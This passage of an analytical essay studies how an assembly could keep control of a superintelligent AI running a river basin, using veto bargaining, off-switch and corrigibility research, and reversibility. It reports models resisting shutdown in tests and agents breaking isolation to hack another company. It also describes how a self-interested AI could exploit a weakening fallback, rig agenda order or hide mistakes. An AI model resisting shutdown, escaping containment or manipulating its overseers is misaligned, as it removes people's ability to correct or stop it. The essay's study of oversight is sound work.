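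Suppose water plans differ only in how much water they add to today's supply. The fallback is 0. The servant wants 10. The commissioner wants only 3, because more water means more flooded land. If she judges plans only by their distance from her ideal, she will accept anything from 0 to 6, since 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is. More generally, Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, show that someone with an ideal of p and a fallback of q below it accepts anything from q to 2p − q.

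The servant therefore proposes 6, and she accepts. This leaves her 3 away from her ideal, as she was before the servant acted. The veto helped her, since without it she would have got 10, but all the benefit of the servant's brilliance went to its own aims.

She wouldn't gain by refusing and waiting for a better offer. Cameron and McCarty report Primo's result that a proposer who knows the other side's wishes makes the same offer however many rounds there are, even if one side is more patient. In the last round, 6 is as good for her as the fallback, so the servant knows she has no reason to hold out for an offer below 6.

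The fallback need not stay at 0. After ten years of relying on the servant, the basin may have let its old pumping stations rust and its engineers retire. Refusing a plan would then leave less water than people had at the start. If the fallback falls to −2, the commissioner will accept anything up to 8, so the servant proposes 8. She ends up 5 away from her ideal, when she began 3 away. With these invented numbers, her position depends on the fallback as follows:

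| Fallback | Servant proposes | Her distance from her ideal | How much closer the veto brings her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| −2 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| −4 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

At −4, the servant gets everything it wants and the veto secures nothing, because the basin can no longer manage without the servant. The commissioner still has every legal right she had at the start.

School budgets in Oregon provide a test of how much the fallback matters. Until 1987, if voters rejected a district's proposed levy, spending fell back to a fixed amount that was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Voters could reject a levy in both periods, but *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal) finds that the higher fallback sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets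 by threatening voters with a bad alternative. An assembly could likewise keep its veto valuable by maintaining the old pumps, though a fallback fixed in dollars would buy less each year as prices rose.

### When the servant must guess her wishes

The commissioner does better if the servant doesn't know what she wants. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, study a proposer who can keep making offers to someone without knowing which outcome that person most prefers. The proposer learns from a refusal, so the commissioner may refuse a plan she likes in order to get one she likes better.

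To adapt their simplest example, suppose the fallback is 0, the servant wants 10, and the commissioner wants either 4 or 6. A servant that knew her ideal would get 8 from the commissioner who wants 4 and 10 from the one who wants 6. A servant that doesn't know might start with a high proposal and lower it after each refusal. If both sides are patient, the commissioner who wants 6 expects lower proposals and refuses the high ones. She ends up with about 8, which is 2 away from her ideal, instead of the 10 she would get from a servant that knew it, which is 4 away.

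Economists would expect that outcome from research on sellers who can't commit to a high price. But Ali and colleagues find another possibility, which they call leapfrogging. The servant starts with a proposal just under 2. A commissioner who wants 4 accepts it, since it is closer to her ideal than 0 is. One who wants 6 refuses, because she expects the next offer to be 10, which is slightly closer to her ideal. Her refusal reveals that she wants 6, so the servant can then propose 10 and stick to it. She accepts because 10 is closer to 6 than 0 is.

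A servant would try this if it thought the commissioner was more than about three times as likely to want 6 as 4. In the general version, under certain conditions, a proposer that leapfrogs gets almost as much as it could by committing to a whole bargaining plan in advance. In the other pattern, when some possible commissioners would prefer the fallback to anything the proposer wants, the commissioner gets roughly her own ideal unless it is extreme. Both patterns can be stable. Ali and colleagues suggest that norms determine which one occurs, so a custom in the basin of expecting the servant to compromise could matter a good deal.

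The same analysis applies to a committee that votes by majority, provided the servant sees only whether a plan passed and not who voted for it. But a superintelligence probably would not have to guess at the commissioner's ideal for long. If it had read forty years of her speeches and letters, it might know her ideal better than she did, in which case she would again get 6 when she wanted 3.

### When a majority holds the veto

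If the whole assembly votes on plans, the servant may play its members off against each other. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who makes a fixed number of proposals. Members vote on each proposal in turn against the current plan, and the winner of the last vote takes effect. They vote sensibly, looking ahead to later rounds, and the proposer can't commit in advance to any later proposal.

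One of their examples has three voters and four options. With the voters as three equal blocs in the assembly and the options as water plans, the blocs' preferences are:

| Bloc | Best | Next | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | No change | Dam | Canal | Wells |
| Centre | Canal | Wells | No change | Dam |
| South | Wells | No change | Dam | Canal |

The servant likes the dam most, then the canal, then the wells, and dislikes the starting option of no change. One majority prefers the wells to no change, another prefers the canal to the wells, and a third prefers the dam to the canal.

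The three votes are easiest to follow by working backwards from the last. If no plan had been adopted by then, the servant would propose wells and win. If wells had been adopted, it would win with the canal, and if the canal had been adopted, it would win with the dam. Members can therefore see that if no plan has been adopted with two votes left, they will end up with the canal, and that if wells have been adopted, they will end up with the dam. So when the servant proposes wells in the first vote, the members are choosing between the dam and the canal. North and South prefer the dam, so they vote for wells, and two votes later the basin gets a dam.

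All three blocs would rather have no change than the dam. They had a veto at every stage and foresaw what would happen, yet the outcome was worse for each of them than the fallback. They could have avoided this by agreeing to refuse everything, but Centre and South would have broken that agreement in the last vote to get their wells. Ali and colleagues suggest that voters who formed a lasting bloc might resist better, but leave open how much better.

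The proposer can be sure of getting its favourite option only if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both the proposer and a majority of voters prefer. When a plan varies in only one way, such as the amount of water, this condition generally fails, and the middle voter's wishes constrain the proposer. When a plan varies in three or more ways, such as water, land and price, Ali and colleagues show that the condition almost always holds in a standard model of voting, even if the voters want nearly the same thing and the proposer wants something very different.

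A majority rule also stops protecting the assembly if the servant can attach payments to its plans. Requiring a larger majority only slows the servant down. An assembly of 101 members that required 91 votes would hold out for at most 11 rounds. The assembly is protected again if at least one member can block any change alone, since she can then insist on the fallback throughout. However, she can also block changes that the other hundred members want.

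Deadlines help the proposer. In the example, if the assembly could reconsider forever, the servant would get only the wells. Members would know that the servant would go on from the canal to the dam, and since a majority prefers the wells to the dam, they would refuse to move past the wells. An order to end shortages within ten years makes this defence harder, because construction has to start eventually. Ali and colleagues note that a proposer without a natural deadline would gain by finding an excuse for one.

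### A veto that nobody uses

Ten years of approving every plan would not show that the commissioner's veto is a formality. In the setter model she also approves everything, and the veto still brings the plan down from 10 to 6. Cameron and McCarty conclude more generally that nobody can infer how strong a veto is from how often its holder uses it. When both sides know each other's wishes, the proposer never makes an offer that the other side would refuse.

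The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of power standby or "virtual" control, and compares it to that of a cowboy who lets his cattle wander and rides in only when some stray. The cowboy controls where the herd goes even on days when he does nothing, because he would have acted if it had gone elsewhere. This suggests that the commissioner can be in charge without intervening often.

But the cowboy has to notice when cattle stray, and he can see them against the grass, whereas the commissioner has to tell a plan worth 6 from a plan worth 10. Suppose she trusts the servant and catches a plan that goes too far only with probability E. If she catches it, she refuses and the fallback of 0 stands. Otherwise, she approves it. A rival servant whose ideal is 10 can propose 6 and end up 4 short for certain, or propose 10 and end up 10 short if she catches it. It will propose 6 only if 10 × E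 is greater than 4, so she must catch more than two in five plans that go too far.

If she catches one in fifty, it will propose 10 every time and occasionally lose. Her record would then show a veto of about one plan in fifty. That might look like proof of vigilance, but a commissioner who could catch every such plan would have no vetoes on her record.

A harsher penalty for getting caught would help. If a refused plan were as bad for the servant as falling 200 short of its ideal, perhaps because the assembly would then shut it down, catching one in fifty would be just enough. This assumes the servant cares about the penalty and the commissioner would impose it.

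She could also get help in noticing. Lupia (1992) models referendums in which voters know the status quo better than the proposal, aren't sure what the proposer wants, and may have credible endorsements to go on. A commissioner who couldn't assess a dam might still learn something if a second AI or the farmers' union opposed it. The endorser would have to understand the plan, though, and she would have to know what the endorser wanted.

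### If the servant is not a rival

A servant that tries to obey wouldn't exploit the commissioner's limits. If it knew that she wanted 3, it would propose 3 rather than use a fallback of −2 to get 8. It also wouldn't arrange votes to get a favourite dam. The bleakest results about vetoes therefore depend on a conflict of aims that a loyal servant doesn't have.

Loyalty doesn't remove all of these problems. A servant might sincerely believe that the commissioner would want 10 if she understood droughts as well as it does, and look for the largest plan she would sign. It would then act exactly like the budget-hungry official in the setter model, though with kinder motives. In the example of the three blocs, majorities prefer wells to no change, the canal to wells, the dam to the canal, and no change to the dam. Every option loses to another, so a servant that tried to follow the majority would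 never settle on a plan. Someone has to decide when the voting stops, and that decision determines which plan wins.

The value of formal authority, E·e·(1 − a)·B, is the same whether congruence falls short of 1 because the servant is selfish or because it honestly misreads the order. However, the commissioner's own mistakes matter more when the servant is loyal. Aghion and Tirole's informed boss is always right, while a real commissioner will sometimes refuse a good plan because she has misunderstood it. In the earlier example, her authority gained 0.2 per plan, and each good plan was worth about 90. If a refusal meant losing the whole plan, mistakenly refusing more than about one good plan in 450 would leave her worse off than having no authority. A loyal servant would probably explain the misunderstanding and resubmit the plan, so the actual loss would be smaller.

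The commissioner can't be certain whether her servant is loyal or a rival. If it is a rival, she should hide her wishes, since it would use them to find the worst plan she would accept. But a loyal servant would use the same knowledge to give her what she wants, so she should tell it everything. An assembly that tells its servant everything because it trusts it gives up much of its bargaining position if the trust turns out to be misplaced.

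A worsening fallback is a problem with either kind of servant. Suppose a loyal servant makes an honest mistake and proposes 7 to a commissioner who wants 3. If the fallback is 0, she refuses, because 7 is further from her ideal. If the fallback has fallen to −2, she accepts even if she sees the mistake, because −2 is further from her ideal than 7. She could ask for a better plan, and a loyal servant would try to provide one, but in an emergency there might be no time. The assembly could prevent this by ordering the servant to keep the old pumps working and to train people to run them. That would cost money every year for equipment the basin almost never used, and eventually a member looking for savings would propose scrapping it.

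## What does the power to shut the system down secure?

A veto blocks one plan at a time. If the assembly comes to distrust the servant itself, it will want to halt everything the servant is doing, including work its members approved years ago.

"Stop" leaves far fewer gaps than "end water shortages within ten years". The water order allowed a vast number of plans that only the servant could compare, while an order to stop ideally allows only one course of action, doing nothing more. The members can give it without knowing anything about dams, and can check whether the servant has obeyed by seeing whether the machines are still moving. They don't need the servant to understand what they value. So the argument from gaps has little force against this power, at least while the servant can stop without hurting anyone.

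### Stopping a servant that runs the pumps

After ten years the servant might control 300 pumps, the gates of a dam and the water supply of two hospitals. Freezing everything as soon as the order came could leave a gate half open and flood the town below, while closing every valve would cut off the hospitals' water. The servant could hand the controls to human crews, but it would have to keep working until they were ready. All of these are ways of stopping, and the order doesn't specify which one to use.

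*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) raises the same difficulty. An AI that runs on one computer can save its work and turn off the power. But if an AI has started constructing a building, it's unclear whether it should immediately stop controlling the heavy machinery, which might endanger people nearby, or take down what it has built, which could keep parts of the AI running for days.

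*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares how the law treats older machines that pose versions of this problem. Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator, because the danger is easy to see and stopping is generally safe. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the very leak that the operators want to avoid, so trained staff shut it down in a set order. On a railway, halting one train affects the others. A servant that ran a river basin would combine the problems of the plant and the railway. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez notes that rules of this kind rarely define that state.

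The servant will probably decide how long a safe handover takes. Suppose it tells the assembly thirty days. An obedient servant would give its honest estimate, but nobody else may know whether three days would be enough, and a faulty servant would run the basin for another month. The assembly could reduce this uncertainty by writing the shutdown procedure before it needs one and rehearsing it every year with the human crews. Perez proposes something similar for today's AI agents, including a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop them at each point where stopping them is possible.

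*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) sets out three conditions for safe shutdown: the system always shuts down on request, it ensures that someone makes the request whenever carrying on would do more harm than good, and shutting down is never harmful. In the basin, shutting down becomes harmful as soon as a hospital depends on the servant, which violates the third condition. The second condition is awkward too, because it makes the servant responsible for telling people when to switch it off, and they wanted the switch partly in case its judgment was bad.

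A shutdown can also affect more people than anyone intended. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable systems. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access returned only on 1 July.

People may also fail to use a switch they have. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle, people mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene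 in cases of deepfakes and fraud, and the technical means in cases involving vehicles, robots and AI agents. These figures are rough because they rely on the models' classifications.

### Why a servant would let people stop it

By definition, a servant that tries to obey will stop when the assembly tells it to. It still matters why a capable system would be disposed to stop, since the reason might hold only under some conditions. A common worry is that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

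*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how a machine could have a reason to keep its off switch. It models a robot that wants what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the robot is off, the person's payoff is 0.

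Suppose the servant is the robot and the assembly is the person. In this invented example, the servant thinks its plan has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 to the assembly and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the servant waits and the members always judge correctly, they allow a good plan and stop a bad one, which is then worth 0, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The servant does better with the switch because it learns about the plan from the members' decision.

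More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a person who always judges correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. This result depends on the person having reasons for pressing the switch. If lightning cut the power at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching itself off, so the robot would have no reason to keep the switch.

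Real members make mistakes. If they misjudge 30 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones, waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8, or 1.8. If both error rates exceed about 43 per cent, waiting has negative value, and the servant would do better to switch itself off than to ask them.

The tolerance for mistakes shrinks as the servant becomes more confident. The table keeps the payoffs of 10 and −20 and changes only how likely the servant thinks the good outcome is:

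| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to perfect judges | Error rate above which deferring doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

If a system already knows how good its plan is, letting a human stop the plan can't improve the result, and it makes the result worse on average if the human's judgment is imperfect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows where it should go and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

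A superintelligence would tend to move down the table as it learned more about the basin and its people, until the members looked to it rather like the toddler. They would still sometimes know things it didn't, for example that a family had moved back into a house assumed to be empty in the plan. But this robot defers because it needs information from people, and a superintelligence will presumably need less of that information every year.

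Designers can't fix this just by making the servant more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value. The loss grows with the number of options the robot has, and a servant planning a river basin has a great many.

### When the servant is wrong about people

The table uses the servant's own probabilities. Suppose the servant believes that a plan has a 99 per cent chance of being good when the true chance is 60 per cent, and the members err 30 per cent of the time. The servant acts without waiting because it thinks acting is worth 9.7, when acting is really worth −2 and waiting is worth 1.8. The basin would have been better off if the servant had listened to the members, even though they are mediocre judges.

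*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this trade-off when a person gives a robot a series of orders and the robot uses them to estimate what she values. If some of her orders don't serve her own values, a robot that acts on a correct estimate can always do better than one that follows every order. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders it would have chosen itself.

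The result can reverse when the robot's model of the person leaves out something relevant. In the simulations, each action had ten features that might matter to the person. A robot that also considered irrelevant features still did better than one that always obeyed. But a robot that was missing some of the relevant features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. In the basin, suppose the servant's model of the members includes water, money and houses but not graves. When they order it to stop digging near an old cemetery, the order looks like a mistake because nothing in the model gives a reason for it.

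Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model of what the human wants is missing something. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often it would have agreed with an order if that order had been the first it received. A certain kind of robot should nearly always agree. If it doesn't, its model is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

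A system that checks how well it predicts a person before it stops obeying her has to run that check on the same software that might be faulty. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a system that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action because it can't tell them apart. It watches a person repeatedly choose the good action, concludes that it predicts her perfectly, and takes the bad one from then on. If the good action was shutting down, the system would pass the check and ignore shutdown orders forever.

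Carey's main example is a game with a possible programming error. A system can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value the gamble has. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, which would make the system count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty system will take the gamble whatever the person says. It therefore loses 50 in one case out of twenty, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 that anyone could win at best.

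Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty system expects to gain from the gamble and has no reason to obey. But if the designers hard-code the system to shut down on command, regardless of its calculations, the person can order the safe option and shut the system down if it does anything else. She then gets 1 when the system works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9 instead of a loss, as long as the faulty system can't avoid the situations in which the switch works.

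This seems right to me as a description of what a shutdown button is for. People need the button most when the system is wrong about what they want, and such a system may also be wrong about whether to obey the button. Carey suggests a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system contained large errors. He thinks this is feasible, though the system would also need some incentive to keep the module.

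### Making obedience part of the design

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction even though most goals would give it reasons not to. It tolerates or helps with people's attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they have broken, and it makes sure people can still correct it after it modifies itself or creates new systems.

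They then study only the shutdown button, as a simplified version of the whole problem. A good design should make the system shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it any reason to prevent or cause the press. The system should also pass this behaviour on to any systems it builds, and do its ordinary work unless the button is pressed.

It's hard to write goals that do all of this. Suppose the servant's work is worth 100 to it, and its designers reward it for shutting down when someone presses a button. If the reward is 50, the servant would prefer that nobody press the button, and if the reward is 150, it would prefer that somebody did and might even cause harm to alarm people into pressing it. Only a reward of exactly 100 leaves it with no preference, and the right amount changes whenever the servant expects its work to be worth more or less.

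Soares and colleagues examine a method that continually adjusts the reward so that the system stays indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. This removes the simple incentives to cause or prevent a shutdown, but it creates two new problems. First, an indifferent system won't spend anything to keep its machinery responsive to the button. If a stop circuit added a dollar to the price of each new pump, the system would leave it out. Second, the system plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads to strange choices. Suppose a coin toss gives it a reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. It should value the toss at 5. But if it arranges for the button to be pressed on tails, it values the toss at 10, because heads is then the only result in which the button stays unpressed.

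Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that the difficulty goes beyond these designs. He proves that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers the shutdown button unpressed will try to stop anyone pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. Agents that distinguish between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

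Patience matters a lot in the basin. A servant that counted each year half as much as the year before would give the tenth year 1/512 of the weight of the first. It would sacrifice almost nothing today to still be running in ten years, but for the same reason it would be bad at building dams. An order with a ten-year deadline needs a patient servant, and Thornley's result suggests that a patient servant is harder to make safe to switch off.

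*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes making shutdown the system's main goal. A system too weak to shut itself down would do useful work because people had promised to switch it off afterwards, and a system strong enough to shut itself down would do so harmlessly. The paper acknowledges risks, including that a system might blow up the world to achieve shutdown. The proposal also suits a short task better than running a water supply, where a sudden shutdown is one of the assembly's fears.

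### A request changes the situation

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks that arguments of this kind prove less than people suppose. He first objects to treating shutdown as one problem, because different behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. The claim that AI could cause human extinction depends on whether a system would shut down on request when its actions were leading to a catastrophe of that size. A system might resist being interrupted while it works through a list of maths problems and still comply when lives are at stake.

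He also argues that a request changes what an agent prefers. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it wants to eat it, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it. On this account, Thornley's theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something has gone wrong, so an agent that cares about the results should reconsider what will happen if it carries on. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also see that carrying on after someone has told it to stop is different from carrying on when no one has.

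This reply works well for a servant that tries to obey, because such a servant cares about what the assembly has asked for. It works less well for a servant with a faulty model of people. In Carey's game, the system receives the request but disregards it, because its error leads it to rate the gamble as excellent. Thorstad suggests that a disobedient agent need not be dangerous, since his dog doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. He acknowledges that someone could answer him by assuming that an agent will be badly confused about human preferences or unconcerned with them, but he thinks they would have to defend that assumption.

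Tying shutdown to circumstances is a problem for the assembly, though not for a philosopher assessing an argument. If the assembly orders the servant to stop when its actions would be catastrophic, and the servant and the members disagree about whether a plan is catastrophic, the servant would be interpreting the one order that was supposed to need no interpretation. The assembly would be wiser to make the order apply whenever it is given, and to use the catastrophic cases to decide how much to spend on making sure the order works.

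Thorstad's argument about lost performance is stronger. Some researchers train systems to have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, so that they won't resist shutdown. In a test on a small grid, an agent could collect coins for two moves, or press a button and continue for five. Ordinary agents often pressed the button and collected more coins. The neutral agents chose at random between the short game and the long one, and Thorstad points out that they would keep doing so however many coins the long game offered. He calls this loss of performance a safety tax. A servant trained this way might be as willing to run the pumps for two years as for ten, which isn't what the assembly ordered.

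### Obedience as insurance

An argument for accepting some of these costs doesn't require anyone to know whether the servant's values are good. It compares what obedience costs if they are good with what it averts if they are bad. With invented values for the basin:

| | The servant obeys a stop order | The servant resists a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Its values are good | 97 | 100 |
| Its values are bad | −10 | −1,000 |

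If the servant's values are good, obedience lowers the value of the outcome by 3, because the members will sometimes stop it when they shouldn't. If its values are bad, obedience raises the value of the outcome by 990, because the members can stop it before it does much damage. So obedience is worth having if the chance of bad values is above about 0.3 per cent. Nobody can currently rule out a chance that small, so the argument for obedience looks strong.

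Anthropic uses this reasoning in the constitution it published for Claude in 2026, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own wider ethical judgment for now, because training is imperfect and could give a model mistaken values without the model or anyone else noticing. Claude may object, and it may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or resist shutdown. Anthropic accepts that this will lead to worse outcomes when disobedience would have been right.

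OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on rules about authority. It ranks instructions in a chain of command and tells models not to adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. The two companies largely agree on whether a model should let people switch it off. But these documents are addressed to the model and give much less guidance on who should shut it down and when. Perez finds that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

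The insurance argument gets weaker as people get worse at using the switch. If frightened or careless members stopped a good servant so often that the loss from obedience rose from 3 to 40, obedience would be worthwhile only if the chance of bad values exceeded about 4 per cent. If they noticed only one bad servant in ten, obedience would save 99 instead of 990, and with the original loss of 3 the threshold would be about 3 per cent. If both were true, it would be about 29 per cent. So the value of the switch depends heavily on the members' ability to tell a good servant from a bad one, which obedience alone can't give them.

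The table also treats the servant's values and its obedience as separate, so a servant with bad values may still obey. Carey's example gives a reason to doubt this, because a single error can damage both. A servant whose values go wrong may be more likely to disobey (the bottom right cell) than to obey (the bottom left). Obedience protects best against bad values if it comes from a part of the system, or of the training, that doesn't fail when the rest does.

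People can misuse the switch deliberately as well as misjudge when to use it. Once the basin depends on the servant, a faction that controls the switch could threaten to cut off a valley that voted against it. The servant would obey by stopping, and people would go thirsty. Anthropic's constitution covers a related case. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or taken control of it without authority, it should stop helping and become passive, but still not resist shutdown or retraining. This limits what thieves can do with the model, but in the basin it would also stop the pumps, so it would protect people only if they could manage without the servant.

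The assembly has to decide how many of its 100 members it takes to shut the servant down. If any one member could do it, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrongful shutdown a year. Requiring 51 votes would almost eliminate these accidents, but it would also delay a justified shutdown and give a majority faction sole control of the switch. One compromise would let a small group order a pause of a few days, while human crews ran the essential pumps, but require a majority for a full shutdown. Even then, stopping the servant would prevent only what it had yet to do, and wouldn't remove a dam that was already there.

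### How far current systems obey

Everything said so far about the loyal servant assumes that it stops when told to. Current systems don't reliably do so, though the evidence is mixed. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for another problem would shut the model down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time and GPT-5 never did, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models complied fully once the instructions explained how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from models trying to finish a task under confusing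 orders. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and the stakes in the test were trivial.

A more serious failure happened in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time, but for several days it didn't know it had a reason to.

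In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the scope of its instructions in internal tests. A company can shelve a model fairly easily when nobody depends on it yet. The assembly would be much slower to switch off a servant that supplied its hospitals, even with the same evidence.

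## Can people notice a bad decision and undo it?

A dam that the servant has finished will still be standing after the assembly shuts the servant down. To remove it, the assembly also needs the power to reverse what the servant has done. Formally it already has that power, since an assembly that can order a dam can also order its removal.

Such an order helps only if four conditions hold. Someone has to notice that the decision was a mistake. The people in charge have to know of a better option, even if it is only what they did before. It has to be physically possible to undo the change. And the people in charge still have to want to undo it by then.

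The assembly reverses a mistake only if all four conditions hold. If each holds 70 per cent of the time when the earlier ones do (an invented figure), the assembly will reverse 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent, of the servant's mistakes. About three-quarters would remain, even though the assembly was fairly good at every step.

### A price, a village and an aquifer

Under the water order, the servant might double the price of water, move a village to make room for a reservoir, or pump an aquifer (a layer of rock or gravel that holds groundwater) nearly dry.

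A bad price is the easiest mistake to undo. The members can bring back last year's price overnight and send out refunds. Noticing the mistake is harder than it sounds, though. Members see their own bills, which don't show that the family next door has stopped washing, or that a farmer who would have survived at the old price has sold up. Cutting the price won't bring back his farm, so even this mistake gets harder to undo the longer it lasts. And if the assembly has spent the extra revenue on schools, many members will no longer want to cut the price.

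The villagers notice at once that they have lost their homes, but the assembly knew they would lose them when it approved the move. The move was a mistake only if the basin didn't need the reservoir, and to find that out the members would have to know how much water there would have been without it. The assembly could drain the reservoir and rebuild the houses, but it couldn't restore the village, because after twenty years many of the old people have died and their children work in the city. Some of those children may prefer the new town, and the people downstream who now drink from the reservoir will want to keep it.

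The aquifer may be impossible to restore, even if everyone wants to. Aquifers can take anywhere from a few wet winters to thousands of years to refill. Where the ground sinks as the water leaves, layers of clay pack together and never hold as much water again. The members can measure the level in the wells, but they may not know whether pumping or drought is lowering it, and by the time the water tastes of salt, most of the damage has happened. Pumping less would leave the basin short of water again, so the members would also need another source, and meanwhile farmers have planted orchards that depend on the pumps.

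When people stop wanting to reverse a decision, it's hard to say what, if anything, has gone wrong. The villagers' children may have learned from experience that the new town is better, in which case there is no mistake left to undo. Or they may have got used to it, as they would have to almost anything, perhaps with encouragement from a persuasive servant. The assembly could make these cases easier to tell apart by writing down, before anyone moves, what would count as failure, such as a reservoir less than half full in eight years out of ten. Members twenty years later could ignore the note, but they would at least have to explain why.

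A servant that tries to obey would undo some mistakes even if nobody could order it to. It will correct a pumping rate when it sees the wells turning salty, because it knows the assembly would want that. So if two basins have the same loyal servant and only one assembly can order reversals, the basins will differ only when people notice something the servant has missed, or when they think a result is bad and it doesn't. This is more likely to happen with graves and orchards than with pumping rates. With a disloyal servant, the power to order reversals could matter for every mistake, but the servant would have reasons to keep people from noticing them.

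### What a way back is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own. The OECD describes this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if they are uncertain and can expect to learn more.

Arrow and Fisher were thinking about wilderness. People can still dam a wild valley next year, but they can't turn a reservoir back into a wild valley, so someone who expects to learn more about the valley's worth should be slower to build, even if he doesn't mind taking risks. The same idea later appeared in Dixit and Pindyck's work on business investment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the two bodies of work are related.

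The assembly can apply this reasoning to a choice between two versions of a plan. With invented values, an irreversible version has a 0.9 chance of being worth 100 to the basin and a 0.1 chance of being worth −400. On average it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50. A reversible version costs 10 more, perhaps because the dam needs gates big enough to let the whole river through. If the plan turns out badly, people notice with probability d, and they then undo it and return the basin to 0, less the extra 10 they have spent. The reversible version is worth

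0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 400 − 10 = 40 + 40d

so it beats the irreversible version only if d is greater than 0.25.

| Chance of noticing a bad plan (d) | Value of the reversible version | Gain over the irreversible version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | −10 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 10 |
| 1 | 80 | 30 |

An assembly that never notices anything has spent 10 on gates it will never open. The calculation also assumes that noticing is enough. If the other three conditions can fail too, d must be the chance that all four hold. The assembly that managed 70 per cent at each step would have a d of 0.24, and it would do very slightly better to build the irreversible dam.

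Delaying a decision can be worth as much as being able to reverse it. If a year's study would show for certain whether the plan was good, and the delay lost 10 in value, the assembly would build only good plans and get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, the same as if it built the reversible version and noticed every mistake. But the members have to be able to understand what the study finds.

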